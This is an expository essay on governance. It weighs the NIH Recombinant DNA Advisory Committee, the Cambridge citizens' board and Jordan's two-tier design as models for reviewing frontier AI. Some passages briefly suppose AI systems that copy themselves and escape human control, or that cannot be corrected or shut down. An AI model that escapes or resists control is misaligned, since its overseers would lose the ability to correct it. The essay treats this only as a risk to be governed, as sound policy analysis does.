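# The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee as a model for standing AI review bodies

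## What the committee was and what a standing AI review body would be

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee was a panel of scientists and public members that advised the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of biomedical research, on the safety and ethics of genetic engineering. NIH founded it in October 1974 and replaced it in April 2019. Its members met in public, reviewed proposals for experiments that often had no precedent, and voted on recommendations to the director. Whether a similar body should oversee frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) depends partly on what the committee did, which is less well known than the conference held just before its first meeting.

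### Recombinant DNA and the first rules

Biologists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983) dates the technique to 1972. It starts with a plasmid, a small loop of DNA separate from a bacterium's chromosome. An enzyme cuts the loop open, a fragment from another species (a fly, a frog, a person) joins the cut ends, and the bacterium takes the loop back in and copies it whenever it divides. The technique caused worry because most laboratories used *Escherichia coli*, strains of which live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, some of them harmful. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, people feared that a harmless microbe might pick up resistance to antibiotics,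 the ability to make a toxin, or genes that cause cancer. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor raised the cancer risk with Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist who did some of the earliest work. Berg's material included genes from a monkey tumour virus, and he held off because he could not be certain that his own staff were safe.

The call for a wider pause also came from scientists. In July 1974, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked researchers everywhere to voluntarily defer experiments that gave bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxin genes, or that linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. They admitted that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated. They also asked the NIH director to consider an advisory committee, and NIH set one up on October 7, about ten weeks later. Many scientists protested,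 but according to the National Library of Medicine, everyone observed the moratorium.

The international meeting that Berg's group had requested took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. According to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976), 150 people attended, including 52 foreign scientists, 16 members of the press and 4 attorneys. The participants concluded, though not unanimously, that most of the work should go ahead under containment matched to the estimated hazard, and that a few experiments should wait. The new committee held its first meeting the day after the conference.

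The committee's main task was to turn the Asilomar principles into rules. A subcommittee produced a draft, which the full committee amended at Woods Hole in July 1975. Most of the people who wrote letters in response complained that the text was too lax, and a second subcommittee wrote another version. In December the members compared all three versions line by line and voted on them item by item. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, then took the result to a public meeting of a different advisory panel and sent some questions back to the committee. On June 23, 1976, he released the NIH Guidelines, the rules for recombinant DNA research that the committee continued to revise for decades.

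### The chain of review

*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes how the 1976 rules assigned responsibility, starting with the investigator, the scientist running the project. The investigator estimated the hazard, chose the safeguards, trained the staff, reported accidents and set all of this out in the grant application. A local committee at the university, later called the institutional biosafety committee, certified that the laboratory met the requirements. NIH's study sections, the panels that already judged grant applications on their science, checked the investigator's estimate. If they and the investigator could not agree, the case went to the national committee or to an NIH office that supported it. The national committee also evaluated new strains of weakened bacteria before the NIH director certified them.

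Shipp and Patterson (2003), in *The National Institutes of Health System for Enhancing the Science*, write that the committee once reviewed all recombinant DNA experiments. Singer's account, written while the system was starting up, suggests instead that the committee wrote the rules and reviewed the hard cases, while others handled the routine ones. The difference matters to anyone thinking of copying the committee, since a part-time panel can review hard cases much more easily than it can review everything.

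The director made the final decision. Under US law the committee was a federal advisory committee, which must meet in public, with limited exceptions, and whose advice does not bind the agency it serves. Steven Rosenberg, the cancer surgeon who proposed the first human gene transfer trial to come before the committee, recalls in *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies* that the members split in 1988 and that the director, James Wyngaarden, thought a divided vote was not good enough for a first attempt. Rosenberg's team supplied more data, and on December 9 the committee approved the protocol 13 to 0, with one abstention.

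In this system, "level" could refer to physical or biological containment. Physical containment ran from P1 to P4. P1 was ordinary good practice in a microbiology laboratory. P2 added safety cabinets for certain operations, P3 kept the whole room below outside air pressure so that air flowed inward, and in a P4 laboratory scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3 and relied on organisms that would struggle to survive if they got out. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For EK2, researchers had to disable the strain until no more than about one in 100 million cells could be expected to survive outside the laboratory, and for EK3 they had to confirm this with feeding tests in animals.

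Every permitted experiment had two required levels, one P and one EK. In shotgun experiments, a biologist chops up all of an organism's DNA and inserts the mixture without knowing which genes are in it. With primate DNA, these experiments needed P3 with EK3, or P4 with EK2, though Singer notes that no EK3 organism yet existed. Bird DNA needed P3 and EK2. Plant DNA needed P2 and EK1, unless the plant was toxic or diseased. DNA from harmless bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* needed only the lowest levels, P1 and EK1. The reasoning was that DNA closer to ours was more likely to do something in a human body, and that mixtures already found in nature were unlikely to produce surprises.

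Six kinds of experiment were prohibited: working with DNA from the more dangerous pathogens, cloning genes for very potent toxins, making plant diseases worse, releasing engineered organisms into the environment, spreading drug resistance where it could undermine treatment, and growing more than 10 litres of anything known to make a harmful product. The committee could grant exceptions to the last prohibition.

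NIH loosened the requirements as experience accumulated, and by 2003 the level of review depended on the kind of experiment in roughly the way Shipp and Patterson set out:

| Kind of experiment | Who reviewed it |
|---|---|
| Work the NIH director had found to pose no risk to health or the environment, and several other exempt classes | Nobody |
| Work using only components from organisms that do not cause disease | Local committee, notified at the start |
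| Work using higher-risk organisms as the source of DNA or as the host | Local committee, which had to approve first |
| Cloning genes for extremely potent toxins | Local committee, plus NIH staff on containment |
| Putting recombinant DNA into human patients | Local committee and the hospital's ethics board, plus review by the national committee |
| Giving a microbe drug resistance it is not known to acquire naturally, where this could compromise disease control | Local committee, national committee and the NIH director, who had to approve |

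All of this depended on NIH funding. An institution that took NIH funds for recombinant DNA research had to follow the Guidelines in all its recombinant DNA work, including privately funded projects, or risk losing eligibility for those funds. This is funding-based jurisdiction, meaning authority that comes from the power to withhold public money rather than from a law that binds everyone. Companies that took no such money could ignore the rules, though from 1980 NIH let them submit their work voluntarily.

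### Members and meetings

Talbot, an NIH official, reports that the committee began as 14 scientists. In 1976, at its own suggestion, it added two lay members, a professor of government and a bioethicist. The December 1978 revision of the Guidelines enlarged it to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about law, professional standards, public attitudes, the environment, public health or something similar. Interested federal agencies sent non-voting representatives. The revision also required each local committee to include at least two people with no tie to the institution, to represent the surrounding community.

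That revision also set a procedure for changing the rules. Anyone could propose an amendment. NIH published it in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, at least 30 days before a committee meeting. The members then considered written comments, heard anyone who wished to speak, and voted in open session. A federal official made the decision and published it. Between December 1978 and August 1982, the Guidelines changed this way about every three months.

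### Three successive jobs

The committee worked mainly on laboratory safety in its early years. By 1982, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, that work was in some ways winding down because research with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe.

In the early 1980s attention moved to engineered organisms meant for use outside the laboratory, such as crops or soil bacteria. The 1976 rules had forbidden their release. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* describes how NIH widened the Guidelines to cover environmental releases. This gave the committee a second kind of case, which its original members, who were laboratory biologists, had not been chosen to judge.

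The committee's longest-running job was reviewing research on human gene transfer, also called gene therapy, which places new genetic material into patients. In April 1983 the committee agreed to help NIH respond to *Splicing Life*, a report on human genetic engineering, and in January 1984 NIH published a plan for the committee to review the first trials. It continued to review trials for more than three decades. The Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014) notes that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), hospital ethics boards and local biosafety committees also oversaw these trials. Some of the later dates below come from *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*.

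- July 1974: Berg and colleagues call for a voluntary moratorium.
- October 1974: NIH founds the committee.
- February 1975: the Asilomar conference, followed the next day by the committee's first meeting.
- June 1976: NIH releases the Guidelines.
- December 1978: first major revision, with a larger committee and a public amendment procedure.
- Early 1980s: environmental release comes within the Guidelines.
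- 1983–84: the committee takes on human gene transfer.
- December 1988: it approves Rosenberg's trial, and his team treats the first patient in May 1989.
- 1995: NIH and the FDA agree to decide jointly which trials need the committee's review.
- July 1996: NIH proposes to abolish the committee, which survives in a reduced role.
- 1999: a patient dies in a gene therapy trial, and scrutiny tightens.
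- 2016: NIH limits the committee's review to trials that meet set criteria of novelty and risk.
- April 2019: NIH ends the review of individual trials and replaces the committee with the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC).

### What would count as a standing review body for AI

Like the committee, a standing review body for AI would be permanent, include both experts and members of the public, follow an open procedure, and review particular cases as they came up.

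Permanence separates a standing body from an inquiry that reports and disbands, like the citizens' board that the Cambridge, Massachusetts, city council convened in 1976 to consider research at Harvard and MIT. Mixed membership means that people from outside the field vote and are not just consulted. An open procedure means published agendas, meetings that outsiders can attend and reasons given in writing. Case-by-case review is the feature most easily lost when the model is copied. NExTRAC has the other three in some form, but its members advise on emerging biotechnologies in general and do not review individual experiments, so an AI panel modelled on it would be a different and much weaker body than one modelled on its predecessor.

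Someone would have to decide what counts as a case for an AI review body. It might be a planned training run, a finished model awaiting release, or a hazardous experiment, such as testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack unaided. This was easier for the biologists, because a researcher could state beforehand which DNA would go into which organism in which room. A developer planning a training run can describe the data and the computing power, but must partly forecast the resulting model's abilities.

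Four other kinds of body do similar work. A company's internal ethics board is the closest in form, but the company appoints its members, sets its agenda and can dissolve it. University biosafety committees also sat inside the institutions they reviewed, but they were not purely internal because federal rules dictated part of their membership and a national body oversaw them.

A testing institute can run experiments on AI models and report the results well without judging whether a risk is worth taking. NIH treated testing and judging as separate tasks. From 1979 it had a programme of experiments to measure the hazards of recombinant DNA, and the committee reviewed its plan and used the findings.

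An auditor checks conduct against an existing standard. NIH did a little of this when it verified that companies' biosafety committees met the membership rules in the Guidelines. By the time Talbot wrote, 51 companies had registered their committees. But the national committee mostly wrote the standard and ruled on experiments that the standard did not yet cover.

Legislation gives a statutory regulator the power to inspect, forbid or fine. The FDA, for example, had the legal power to stop a gene therapy trial. The committee could only advise, and the NIH director, who could refuse permission, could enforce a refusal only through a laboratory's funding.

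### The positions and what divides them

Those who would copy the committee argue that it let risky science proceed and that researchers, the public and the courts came to accept its decisions as legitimate. Some opponents object to experts policing themselves. They expect capture, where an overseer serves the interests of those it oversees, and want outsiders to hold the deciding votes. Others don't object to relying on experts but think advice is too weak, and would go straight to a legal regulator or private auditors.

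An AI review body might not have the committee's reach. NIH paid for the great majority of recombinant DNA research in the 1970s, while private money builds frontier AI, so it is unclear what an AI committee could withhold. Openness would also be harder, because biologists generally meant to publish what they brought to the committee, while AI developers guard their methods for profit and security. It is disputed whether the committee revised its rules in step with the evidence, and quickly enough. The committee's independence was also open to question from the start, because 13 of the 14 members on the July 1976 roster that Singer reproduces were scientists, and the chairman was NIH's own deputy director for science.

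The evidence is mixed on whether such a committee is useful once a regulator exists. The Institute of Medicine concluded in December 2013 that most of the committee's individual reviews no longer added anything to existing oversight and might be holding research back, as reported in Medical Xpress' *New IOM report assesses oversight of clinical gene transfer protocols* (2013). But it also recommended that NIH consider using the committee as the model for reviewing human research with other emerging technologies.

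## The case for an AI committee built on this model

Most people who have wanted to reuse the committee were thinking about medicine, and few have applied the idea to AI, but their arguments add up to a fairly simple case for an AI committee. A government can set up an advisory committee quickly, under powers it already has. The committee works out its rules from the proposals it receives, so it can start before anyone fully understands the hazard. Meanwhile, the risky work continues under conditions that outsiders can read, criticise and try to change.

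NIH's experience in the 1980s supports the first point. Several leaders in Congress wanted a new agency to regulate human genetics, but according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, the committee prevented this by offering to review gene therapy trials. The offer was credible because universities and companies, with few exceptions, had accepted NIH's voluntary oversight of laboratory work in the late 1970s. Supporters could see a similar opening for AI in 2026. ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes Congress weighing a long list of measures while the Trump administration regularly stops releases of frontier models on criteria it has not specified. An advisory committee could not decide what the law should be, but it would have to discuss its criteria in public.

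The committee's rules for gene therapy show how it could prepare for cases before they arrived. Its gene therapy working group first met in October 1984, four years before the committee took up Rosenberg's trial. The 15 members were four laboratory scientists, three clinicians, three ethicists, three lawyers and two specialists in public policy. They drafted a list of points for researchers to address when proposing a trial. NIH published it for comment in January 1985 and received only 15 comments, mostly on small technical matters. The group still had to settle the larger question of germline changes, which a patient's children would inherit. On April 1, a scientist, an ethicist and a lawyer from the group wrote a paragraph saying that the committee would not "at present" consider such proposals, though it would consider treatments that affected only the patient. The full committee approved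 a polished version a month later. Doctors could therefore start on the less worrying treatments while the others waited, and Congress did not have to pass a law about either. Critics could point out that the "at present" exclusion lasted until 2019.

The Institute of Medicine made the strongest claim for openness in its report on gene transfer, which said that the committee had "engendered trust and credibility" by engaging the public in a focused discussion. But the report also attributes the improvement in public opinion of gene therapy to the promise of treatments and cures, so it's hard to tell how much of the trust came from the committee's work.

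### Jordan's design

Jordan (2019), a specialist in public administration at Virginia Tech, complained in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* that many people had called for AI review boards without addressing how to build one. She compared the three kinds of board that already reviewed American research: institutional review boards, which protect human subjects; animal care committees, which oversee experiments on animals; and biosafety committees, which apply the NIH Guidelines. She thought biosafety committees were probably the best model for AI because they dealt with the most uncertain science and had a national committee above them.

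Her design has two tiers. Each institution doing AI research would have a local AI research review committee of at least seven people, with expertise in designing and programming AI and at least one member from outside the institution. The committee would have professional staff and a named official accountable for it. It would also file an assurance with the government, a formal commitment to meet set standards. It would judge only how a particular project might cause harm and how likely that harm was, not the quality of the project's methods or the value of AI in general.

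A federal committee would sit above these and review the hard cases. Jordan says it should work like NExTRAC, then six months old, but unlike NExTRAC it would review individual projects. In substance she was copying the older Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. She did not want a national body to review everything, because the number and range of projects might overwhelm it. The existing system already relied heavily on local boards. In September 2019, 11,913 human-subjects boards and 1,362 biosafety committees were registered with federal offices.

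Jordan adapted biologists' four risk groups for microbes to decide which projects go up for review. The groups are based on how severe the harm could be and whether a remedy exists.

| AI risk group | What the system might do | Jordan's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No threat to the welfare of people or animals, or to their ability to make decisions | Game software that predicts how a player will do and adjusts the game |
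| 2 | Limited interference, if nobody takes preventive or corrective steps in time | Diagnostic software that leaves doctors worse at diagnosing without it |
| 3 | Significant interference, including with people's sense of themselves; developers should build countermeasures alongside the system | AI that forms emotional bonds with people |
| 4 | Irreparable interference, with countermeasures a long way off | Superintelligent systems that copy themselves and escape human control |

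A parallel scale covers autonomous machines, running from robot vacuum cleaners in group 1 to fully autonomous humanoid robots in group 4.

These groups mostly classify an AI system by its effects on the people around it. They have no obvious place for a model that is pleasant to its users but also good at finding security holes in other people's software. Jordan treats that danger separately as dual-use research, meaning legitimate work that someone could use to cause harm, and would have the federal committee review it where possible. For a frontier AI developer in 2026, this brief provision would probably matter more than the four groups.

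Sorting projects by type is also a problem. Gillum (2025) objects to proposed biosecurity legislation that concentrates on pathogens, samples and laboratory access and assumes that risk is easy to spot. He points out that some biology experiments now happen on laptops and that data crosses borders easily. Almost all AI research is like this. A local committee would have to assign a project to a group before the system was built, and the finished system might belong in a different one. Jordan warns against rigid procedures, but her design has no provision for moving a project to another group once it is under way.

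The public register would list every project, with at least its location, duration and source of funding. Jordan took this idea from clinical trial registries. She expected developers to object that it would expose trade secrets, and answered that drug companies already register trials without losing theirs.

Jordan also says that Congress would have to authorise the federal committee explicitly before it could review projects regularly. Congress would also have to decide where to put it, and her options include a new independent commission, the White House science office and the Office of Research Integrity, which deals with research misconduct. The need for authorisation removes much of the appeal of starting without legislation. Universities and companies could set up the local committees on their own, but nothing would then require them to refer difficult cases to the federal committee.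 NIH could manage without a statute in 1974 because it already funded most of the research.

### One project, step by step

Suppose a university laboratory is building a companion program for children, which learns each child's moods and adapts to them. If the laboratory submitted each phase of testing as a new proposal, Jordan's scheme would work like this:

1. The lead researcher fills in a form describing the team, the system, the people who will interact with it, the risks and benefits, where the work will happen, network access and security, and any ties to industry. The form also covers plans for publication and possible dual uses. The project goes on the public register.
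2. The first tests use stress signals in an automated environment, with no people involved. This is group 2 work. The local committee has to approve it before it starts, and nobody else does.
3. The laboratory wants to try the program on healthy adult volunteers under supervision. The local committee and the human-subjects board must both approve. The federal committee reviews the plan and gives its advice before the laboratory enrols anyone.
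4. The laboratory wants to put the program in family homes, where it will keep changing its own behaviour. This proposal belongs in group 3, because children may become attached to the program. The local committee and the federal committee both review it, and the federal committee advises on how to contain the system and how to help anyone it harms.
5. The laboratory proposes a release with no reliable way to correct the program or shut it down. This puts the project in the highest tier of review, before both committees.

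Jordan's proposal doesn't clearly give anyone the power to refuse at the last stage. The equivalent tier in the NIH Guidelines requires approval from both the NIH director and the local committee, whereas Jordan calls only for review by the two committees and doesn't name an official to make the final decision. Her closing pages ask who should be responsible if AI research causes harm, but leave open whether it would be the researcher, the institution's official or the reviewers.

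Her exemptions are also out of date. They would let anyone buy a commercially available AI system and study its characteristics without review. That was reasonable when the typical product was a robot vacuum cleaner. It seems less reasonable now that the federal government is holding back some commercial models, since a researcher might buy a model to test whether it can plan a cyberattack.

Relatively little of the design comes from the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee itself:

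| Feature | Where Jordan found it |
|---|---|
| A federal committee for the riskiest projects | The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee |
| Fixed categories of research, with safety levels to match | The NIH Guidelines and the local biosafety committees |
| Review of work with military or national security implications | Biosafety committees, some of which review work on potential weapons agents |
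| A short statement of ethical principles, assurances to the government and a public register | Human-subjects boards and the registries for clinical trials |
| Members with practical knowledge of AI systems, and someone to speak for the AI as it becomes more capable | Animal care committees, where veterinarians play a similar part |

The committee can claim some credit for the second row, since it wrote the Guidelines. The idea in the last row also appears in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), which suggests human-subjects boards and animal care committees as partial models for overseeing research that might affect the welfare of AI systems.

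### Two proposals from medicine

The Institute of Medicine was cautious about using the RAC as a model. It asked the NIH director to convene a temporary working group to consider whether other new technologies needed extra oversight and a place for public deliberation. If they did, the Institute recommended that NIH use the RAC as "one possible model". The Institute favored a public forum on emerging science that would also advise local boards. It wanted this body to collect reports of harm from related trials and look for patterns, which no single hospital can do. The body would review individual proposals only when the NIH director, after consulting local boards, identified them as exceptional.

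That proposal was for clinical research, and the Institute gave nanotechnology, synthetic biology and neurobiology as fields that raised similar questions. Such a body might review an AI system that made treatment decisions in a trial, but it would have no reason to look at a company training a general-purpose model. The Institute had just found much of the committee's work redundant, and it wanted any new process to fill gaps left by existing regulators. AI regulation has more gaps, so the recommendation may fit AI better than it fitted gene therapy. Pooling reports of harm would be particularly useful, because a developer that discovers a failure in its own model has no routine way of learning whether its competitors have seen the same thing.

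In *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2021), Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi address a harder subject, changes to DNA in eggs, sperm or embryos that later generations inherit. Walters had been one of the three ethicists on the 1984 working group. They call oversight of gene transfer by an advisory committee to a funding agency "in many ways a historical anomaly".

Under the proposal, a technical committee attached to the FDA would have a "RAC-like role", meeting in public three times a year to review the safety and effectiveness of genome editing. The FDA would consider individual applications in confidence. A separate bioethics commission, appointed by the president, would seek out the views of the public, religious groups and others, and set criteria for deciding when society agreed enough for trials to begin. It would publish its findings for 60 days of comment, and the health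 secretary would be legally required to respond within 180 days. The secretary would have the final say on particular trials. An international forum would meet every three to five years to compare what countries were doing.

The duty to respond would be worth copying for AI. An agency that ignores its advisers has to explain itself in writing, which gives their advice some weight without giving them a veto. The division of labour makes sense too, because someone who can judge whether a model can write malicious software has no special claim to decide how much of that risk the public should accept. But Walters and his colleagues also want Congress to authorise the commission and fund it separately, to keep it independent. Both of these detailed plans come from people who admire the old committee but conclude that its successor would need an act of Congress.

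### The safety record

The most common argument drawn from recombinant DNA is that the precautions worked. Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses it against the belief that a country must drop its safety rules to win an AI race. Citing a 2008 *Nature* article by Berg, Abiri says that the Asilomar scientists' moratorium and tiered containment led to decades of research "without a single documented public health incident". Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* (2023) also relies on Berg's article, and calls the biotechnology industry a model for AI to aspire to. As further evidence, it reports that a Google search turned up no headlines about concerns over gene splicing. It also says that the committee "still functions", although NIH had replaced it four years earlier.

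This is a single claim from a participant, mainly about the Asilomar conference and the safety rules. The committee deserves some of the credit because it turned the conference's principles into working rules and kept revising them. It is harder to tell whether the rules prevented anything.

The hazard was probably small to begin with. The Institute of Medicine found that early fears about gene transfer, such as the accidental creation of infectious organisms and harm to third parties, "have not been borne out". NIH also relaxed its rules over time, until a good deal of laboratory work needed no review. If strict containment had been preventing serious harm, some of that harm should have appeared once the rules were relaxed.

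A defender of the committee can reply that NIH relaxed the rules in the right places. It kept the tightest review for the most worrying experiments, such as those that could spread drug resistance, and it funded research into the hazards. This reply is fair but hard to test, because most of the companies that would make a natural comparison, those that took no NIH money and were free to ignore the rules, complied anyway.

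The phrase "no public health incident" also leaves out the patient who died in a gene therapy trial in 1999, in a field where the committee had reviewed proposals for a decade. One death in a trial is not a public health incident in the sense Berg meant, since he was writing about experiments that might endanger the public. But anyone who uses the record to recommend the committee should count all the work it oversaw.

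The record shows that research flourished under review, and that biologists found out how small the hazard was without harming the public. It tells us much less about how a committee would cope with a large hazard. Abiri himself says that artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, "offers no second chances", because nobody could recall or repair a system that had escaped control. The committee's method was to start strict, watch what happened and relax. An AI committee could use that method for limited trials of a new model, but not for a release whose first serious failure could not be undone.

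### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Few people have proposed the committee by name as a model for frontier AI. Jordan's proposal is the clearest example, but it dates from 2019, before today's frontier models existed. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024), a study of review boards inside companies, lists an "AI Research Review Committee", Jordan's term, among ideas that were still theoretical.

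Recent writers on AI who discuss the recombinant DNA debate have mostly focused on parts of it other than the advisory committee. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Asilomar as evidence that scientists will sometimes accept bans on research. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) prefers the Cambridge citizens' board, whose members included a nurse and a nun. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* counts biotechnology among its precedents and concludes that self-policing by experts is never enough.

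A May 2026 column, Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, asks why biologists can stop themselves when AI developers can't. Its main example is mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, which could slip past our immune systems. In 2024 researchers in the field called for nobody to create it, and so far nobody has. The column lists five conditions that made this possible:

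- The researchers agreed that nobody could contain the harm.
- Investors had put no money into the dangerous part of the work.
- The field was small enough to coordinate.
- No government had staked its competitive position on getting there first.
- The pioneers were willing to give up their own projects.

Similar conditions helped both the 1974 moratorium and the committee, which started with a small field that had already agreed to wait. According to Quartz, Berg said that most of the scientists at Asilomar worked in public institutions and could speak freely, whereas most AI scientists work for private companies. Anyone who copies the committee's procedures therefore can't count on the same cooperation.

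Some proposals come closer to the committee without adopting it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), a plan for controlling dangerous biological data, draws lessons from NIH's oversight of research. It treats the NIH Guidelines partly as a warning, because they apply only to institutions that accept NIH grants. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends independent review, containment in proportion to the risk and public transparency for biological research that uses AI, all of which were features of the committee's work. The Trump administration's July 2026 policy on high-risk life sciences also resembles the old arrangement in one respect. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), it sets up an oversight body to review AI in biological research instead of cutting off funds for it. The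 second paper and the policy both deal with AI as a tool in biology, which is a small part of what a frontier AI committee would have to cover.

The best evidence that researchers will accept this kind of review comes from Stanford University. Bernstein, Rajala and Levi (2021), in *ESR*, describe an Ethics and Society Review that gives AI researchers feedback on how their proposed projects might harm society, a question that human-subjects boards don't consider. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the failure to include affected people in the research plan, dual use and unrepresentative data. Of the researchers surveyed or interviewed afterwards, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to submit another. These self-reports don't show that any project became safer. The panel reviewed the work of university researchers, who had much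 less to lose from a delay than a company with a product to launch.

The federal plans of mid-2026 approach the problem through the developers. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) recounts that OpenAI published a blueprint for national legislation on June 2, a day after a White House executive order on advanced AI and in the same week as a bipartisan draft bill. ARI's alternative, published in August, would require each large developer's own safety framework to meet minimum federal standards.

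## The case that experts should not police themselves

Critics of self-policing mostly accept that recombinant DNA research went safely and that people came to trust it. They credit that trust to the mayors, councillors and residents who made the scientists argue their case in public and then changed the terms, rather than to the scientists who paused their own work, met at Asilomar and wrote rules, who usually get the credit. If the critics are right, an expert panel on AI attached to a government department would copy the less important part of the history.

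### Aidinoff and Kaiser's argument

Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser, a historian of science at MIT, make this case in their essay for Issues in Science and Technology and at greater length in a chapter of Jamieson, Kearney and Mazza's *Realizing the Promise and Minimizing the Perils of AI for Science* (2025). They first argue that people who build a powerful technology often try to set its limits but never get to do so alone. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission. Some refused, so he persuaded a few journals to hold papers back. Soviet physicists noticed the gap in publications and took it to confirm that a bomb was possible. A few years later the US government controlled the information, materials and staff, and after the war officials used secrecy rules against scientists who criticised them.

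Their second premise is that scientific training doesn't teach anyone to predict how a society will respond to an invention, so inventors are poor judges of where the limits belong. Researchers failed to foresee the Cold War secrecy system, the public fight over recombinant DNA and the popularity of the lie detector.

The lie detector also supplies the third premise, that a technology can spread unchecked if nobody outside the field bargains over it. John Larson, a physiology student and police officer, tried his version on a real crime in 1921. Judges kept the results out of court, but employers could use the machine as they liked. In 1983 the US Office of Technology Assessment estimated that employers outside the federal government gave more than a million tests a year when hiring.

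Recombinant DNA is their example of the bargaining going well. Asilomar and the NIH Guidelines were only the start, and residents of several towns then scrutinised the rules and added to them. Aidinoff and Kaiser draw three principles for AI:

1. Self-policing by researchers is not enough, especially once a technology has left the laboratory.
2. Oversight has to include people outside the research community. Long negotiation with them can build trust and produce clear rules for universities and companies alike.
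3. Reviews have to recur, and cover how people use the technology as well as the technology itself. Civic organisations with a history of defending rights need real power in them.

The nuclear example supports the first principle better than the second. Control passed from the physicists to outsiders, but those outsiders were officials who excluded the public. The argument therefore depends mostly on the recombinant DNA case, especially Cambridge, Massachusetts.

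### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

Harvard wanted to renovate a laboratory for P3 work, the second-highest level of physical containment. Some of its own biologists objected, and a local weekly made the plan its lead story. The city council held a hearing on June 23, 1976, the day NIH released its Guidelines. Mayor Alfred Vellucci opened the hearing by saying "no one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake". According to Cambridge Day (2026), he loathed Harvard and warned of something crawling out of the laboratory "such as a Frankenstein". When questioners asked whether there was zero risk, the scientists answered in probabilities, which didn't reassure people.

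After a second hearing on July 7, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976). Later accounts give the length as six months. The magazine, whose contributors opposed the research, complained that Harvard had arranged the speakers on both sides. It also noted that the moratorium didn't cover the lower-containment work already under way at Harvard and MIT.

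The council also asked for a citizens' board. The city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he had chosen its members (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He rejected a panel of biologists because the dispute was among biologists, and he doubted he could find any without fixed views. He settled on nine residents, including a structural engineer, a businessman who had been mayor, a nun who worked for a hospital, a public health nurse and a doctor certified in infectious diseases. The health commissioner chaired the board at first but gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest.

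The board was asked to decide whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. It could ask Harvard and MIT for reports and laboratory plans, and hire consultants if Sullivan approved, but like the national committee it was advisory and couldn't forbid anything. Its advice mattered because the council had already stopped the work and was threatening a complete ban.

The members met twice a week through the autumn. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. Park and Thacher's *Dealing With Experts* (1977) describes witnesses ranging from NIH officials to laboratory technicians, in both open and closed sessions. Sheldon Krimsky, who sat on the board, wrote there that many assurances of safety rested on analogy, evolutionary theory and a narrow base of data. Some members doubted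 that results from ideal conditions would hold in an ordinary laboratory. They also noticed that the Guidelines concentrated on short-term risks, although a hazardous organism might take years to cause illness. The board therefore recommended a national register of people doing the research, to track their health.

All the members agreed that the research could go ahead under somewhat stricter rules than NIH's. On February 7, 1977, the council rejected Vellucci's amendment banning it and then adopted the board's proposals 9 to 0. Vellucci voted in favour, and Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, reports that he also filed an affidavit recording his opposition. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) took the NIH Guidelines as its base and made these changes:

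| Subject | What Cambridge added |
|---|---|
| Who had to follow the Guidelines | Everyone doing recombinant DNA experiments in the city, with or without NIH money |
| University biohazards committees | Members from several disciplines, someone from the technical staff, and at least one outsider approved by the city's Health Policy Board |
| Staff | Compulsory training, a safety manual for the city to review, checks for escaped organisms in workers' intestines, and reports of unusual illnesses |
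| Organisms | Tests for purity and for resistance to common antibiotics |
| Most hazardous experiments | A ban on anything needing more than P3 with EK2 |
| Later relaxation by NIH | No effect in Cambridge until the city's own committee approved it |
| Enforcement | A standing city committee with site visits, fines of $200 a day, and closure of the laboratory |

Under the ban, shotgun experiments with bird DNA could go ahead in Cambridge, but the same work with primate DNA could not, because the federal rules required stronger containment for it than the city allowed. The city also required outside members on local committees before NIH, whose rules didn't do so until December 1978.

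McKibben (1980) reports in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* that the council revived the board to look at commercial production, which it had not considered in 1976. Cambridge then set stricter rules for companies than it had first set for universities. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) still requires anyone proposing to use recombinant DNA to get a permit and agree to reasonable inspections. The city committee also still exists, under a slightly different name. This history is an excellent example of Aidinoff and Kaiser's third principle.

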